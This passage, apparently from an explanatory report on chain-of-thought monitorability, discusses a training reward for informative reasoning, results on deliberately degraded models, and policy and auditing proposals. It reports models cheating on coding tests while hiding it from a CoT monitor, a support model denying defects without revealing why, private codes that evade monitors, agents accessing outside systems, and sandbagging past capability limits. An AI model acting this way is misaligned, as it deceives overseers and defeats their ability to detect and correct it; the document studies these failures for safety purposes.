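Developers could also train models to make their CoTs more useful. The method that Bakker and Anwar propose compares several CoTs and outputs that a model has written for the same prompt. The reward for each pair is

reward = [log p(output given its own CoT) − log(average p(output given each CoT))] / length of output

Suppose there are four pairs, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero, because none of them would help predict it.

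The method caps the reward for the most informative CoTs so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model if the same CoT starts to lead to different outputs, which discourages the model from earning the reward by giving words new private meanings.

One of the degraded models used in the test cheated on coding tests and hid this from a CoT monitor. Another, built for customer support, had been given documents about monitoring and learned to deny product defects without explaining why in its CoT.

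| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Recall before | Recall after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the coding test, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of runs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less, even though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, although its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for changed meanings, the monitor caught more of the cheating, 54.5%, but its false alarm rate was also higher, at 20.1%.

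The method also recovered some of the reasoning lost when developers train models to write less. On difficult science questions, one model regained 56% of its lost monitorability and kept 80% of its reduction in tokens. On models nobody had deliberately degraded, the extra training improved every monitor in the earlier table, including the probe.

However, a CoT can be informative without being readable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that a CoT must carry information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this isn't sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to extract the information or may judge it badly. A private code could carry a lot of information and earn a high reward. The penalty discourages new codes, but it would also protect any code the starting model already had, because it keeps meanings close to that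 model's.

Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its CoT. On the science questions, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its CoT once they accounted for length. But they haven't shown that the method works on monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. Training also can't make a model need its CoT, so it can raise c and s but not n.

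The improvement is also hard to measure. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three other training methods, one of which rewards the model according to a monitor's judgements. It uses two scores, one based on an upper bound for the monitor's recall and the other on a lower bound. Both generally improved, but on individual tasks they could lead to different conclusions. A developer that published only the more favourable score could therefore claim progress that the other score didn't support.

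### Limits on designs that nobody can monitor

Some proposals would restrict what developers build. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability results, avoid training CoTs to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need a CoT for long reasoning. For instance, a developer might reject an algorithm change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Pachocki wants to turn companies' voluntary commitments into widely mandated safety standards that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

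The evidence for these proposals comes mainly from what happened without them. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, point to incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to outside systems or ran commands on them. They argue that developers shouldn't gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports their argument, since investigators relied heavily on written reasoning. These cases show why a limit would be useful, but they don't show that companies would keep to one.

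The Forum's norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal", so other considerations can override them. A company in a race usually has such considerations, including the large amount of computing power that looped models can save. OpenAI has said that it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it didn't specify the limit in that statement.

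A rule about architecture also wouldn't cover the gains in no-CoT capability that draganover attributes to better text prediction. Some researchers think readable reasoning is too fragile to base an industry standard on.

Requiring a minimum level of monitorability would avoid both problems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Under a standard based on that definition, a developer could make up for a less informative CoT with better monitoring of actions or activations. The developer would have to show that the combination worked, including on tasks the model could complete without writing out its reasoning.

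Outsiders would find this difficult to check. The Forum doesn't recommend that companies publish raw CoTs, because public attention could create pressure to make them look presentable. Auditors would therefore need confidential access to the reasoning, and to the model itself if they wanted to test its activations or find out what it could do without a CoT. They would also have to allow for sandbagging, since a model that could underperform without detection might appear to be within a capability limit that it actually exceeds.
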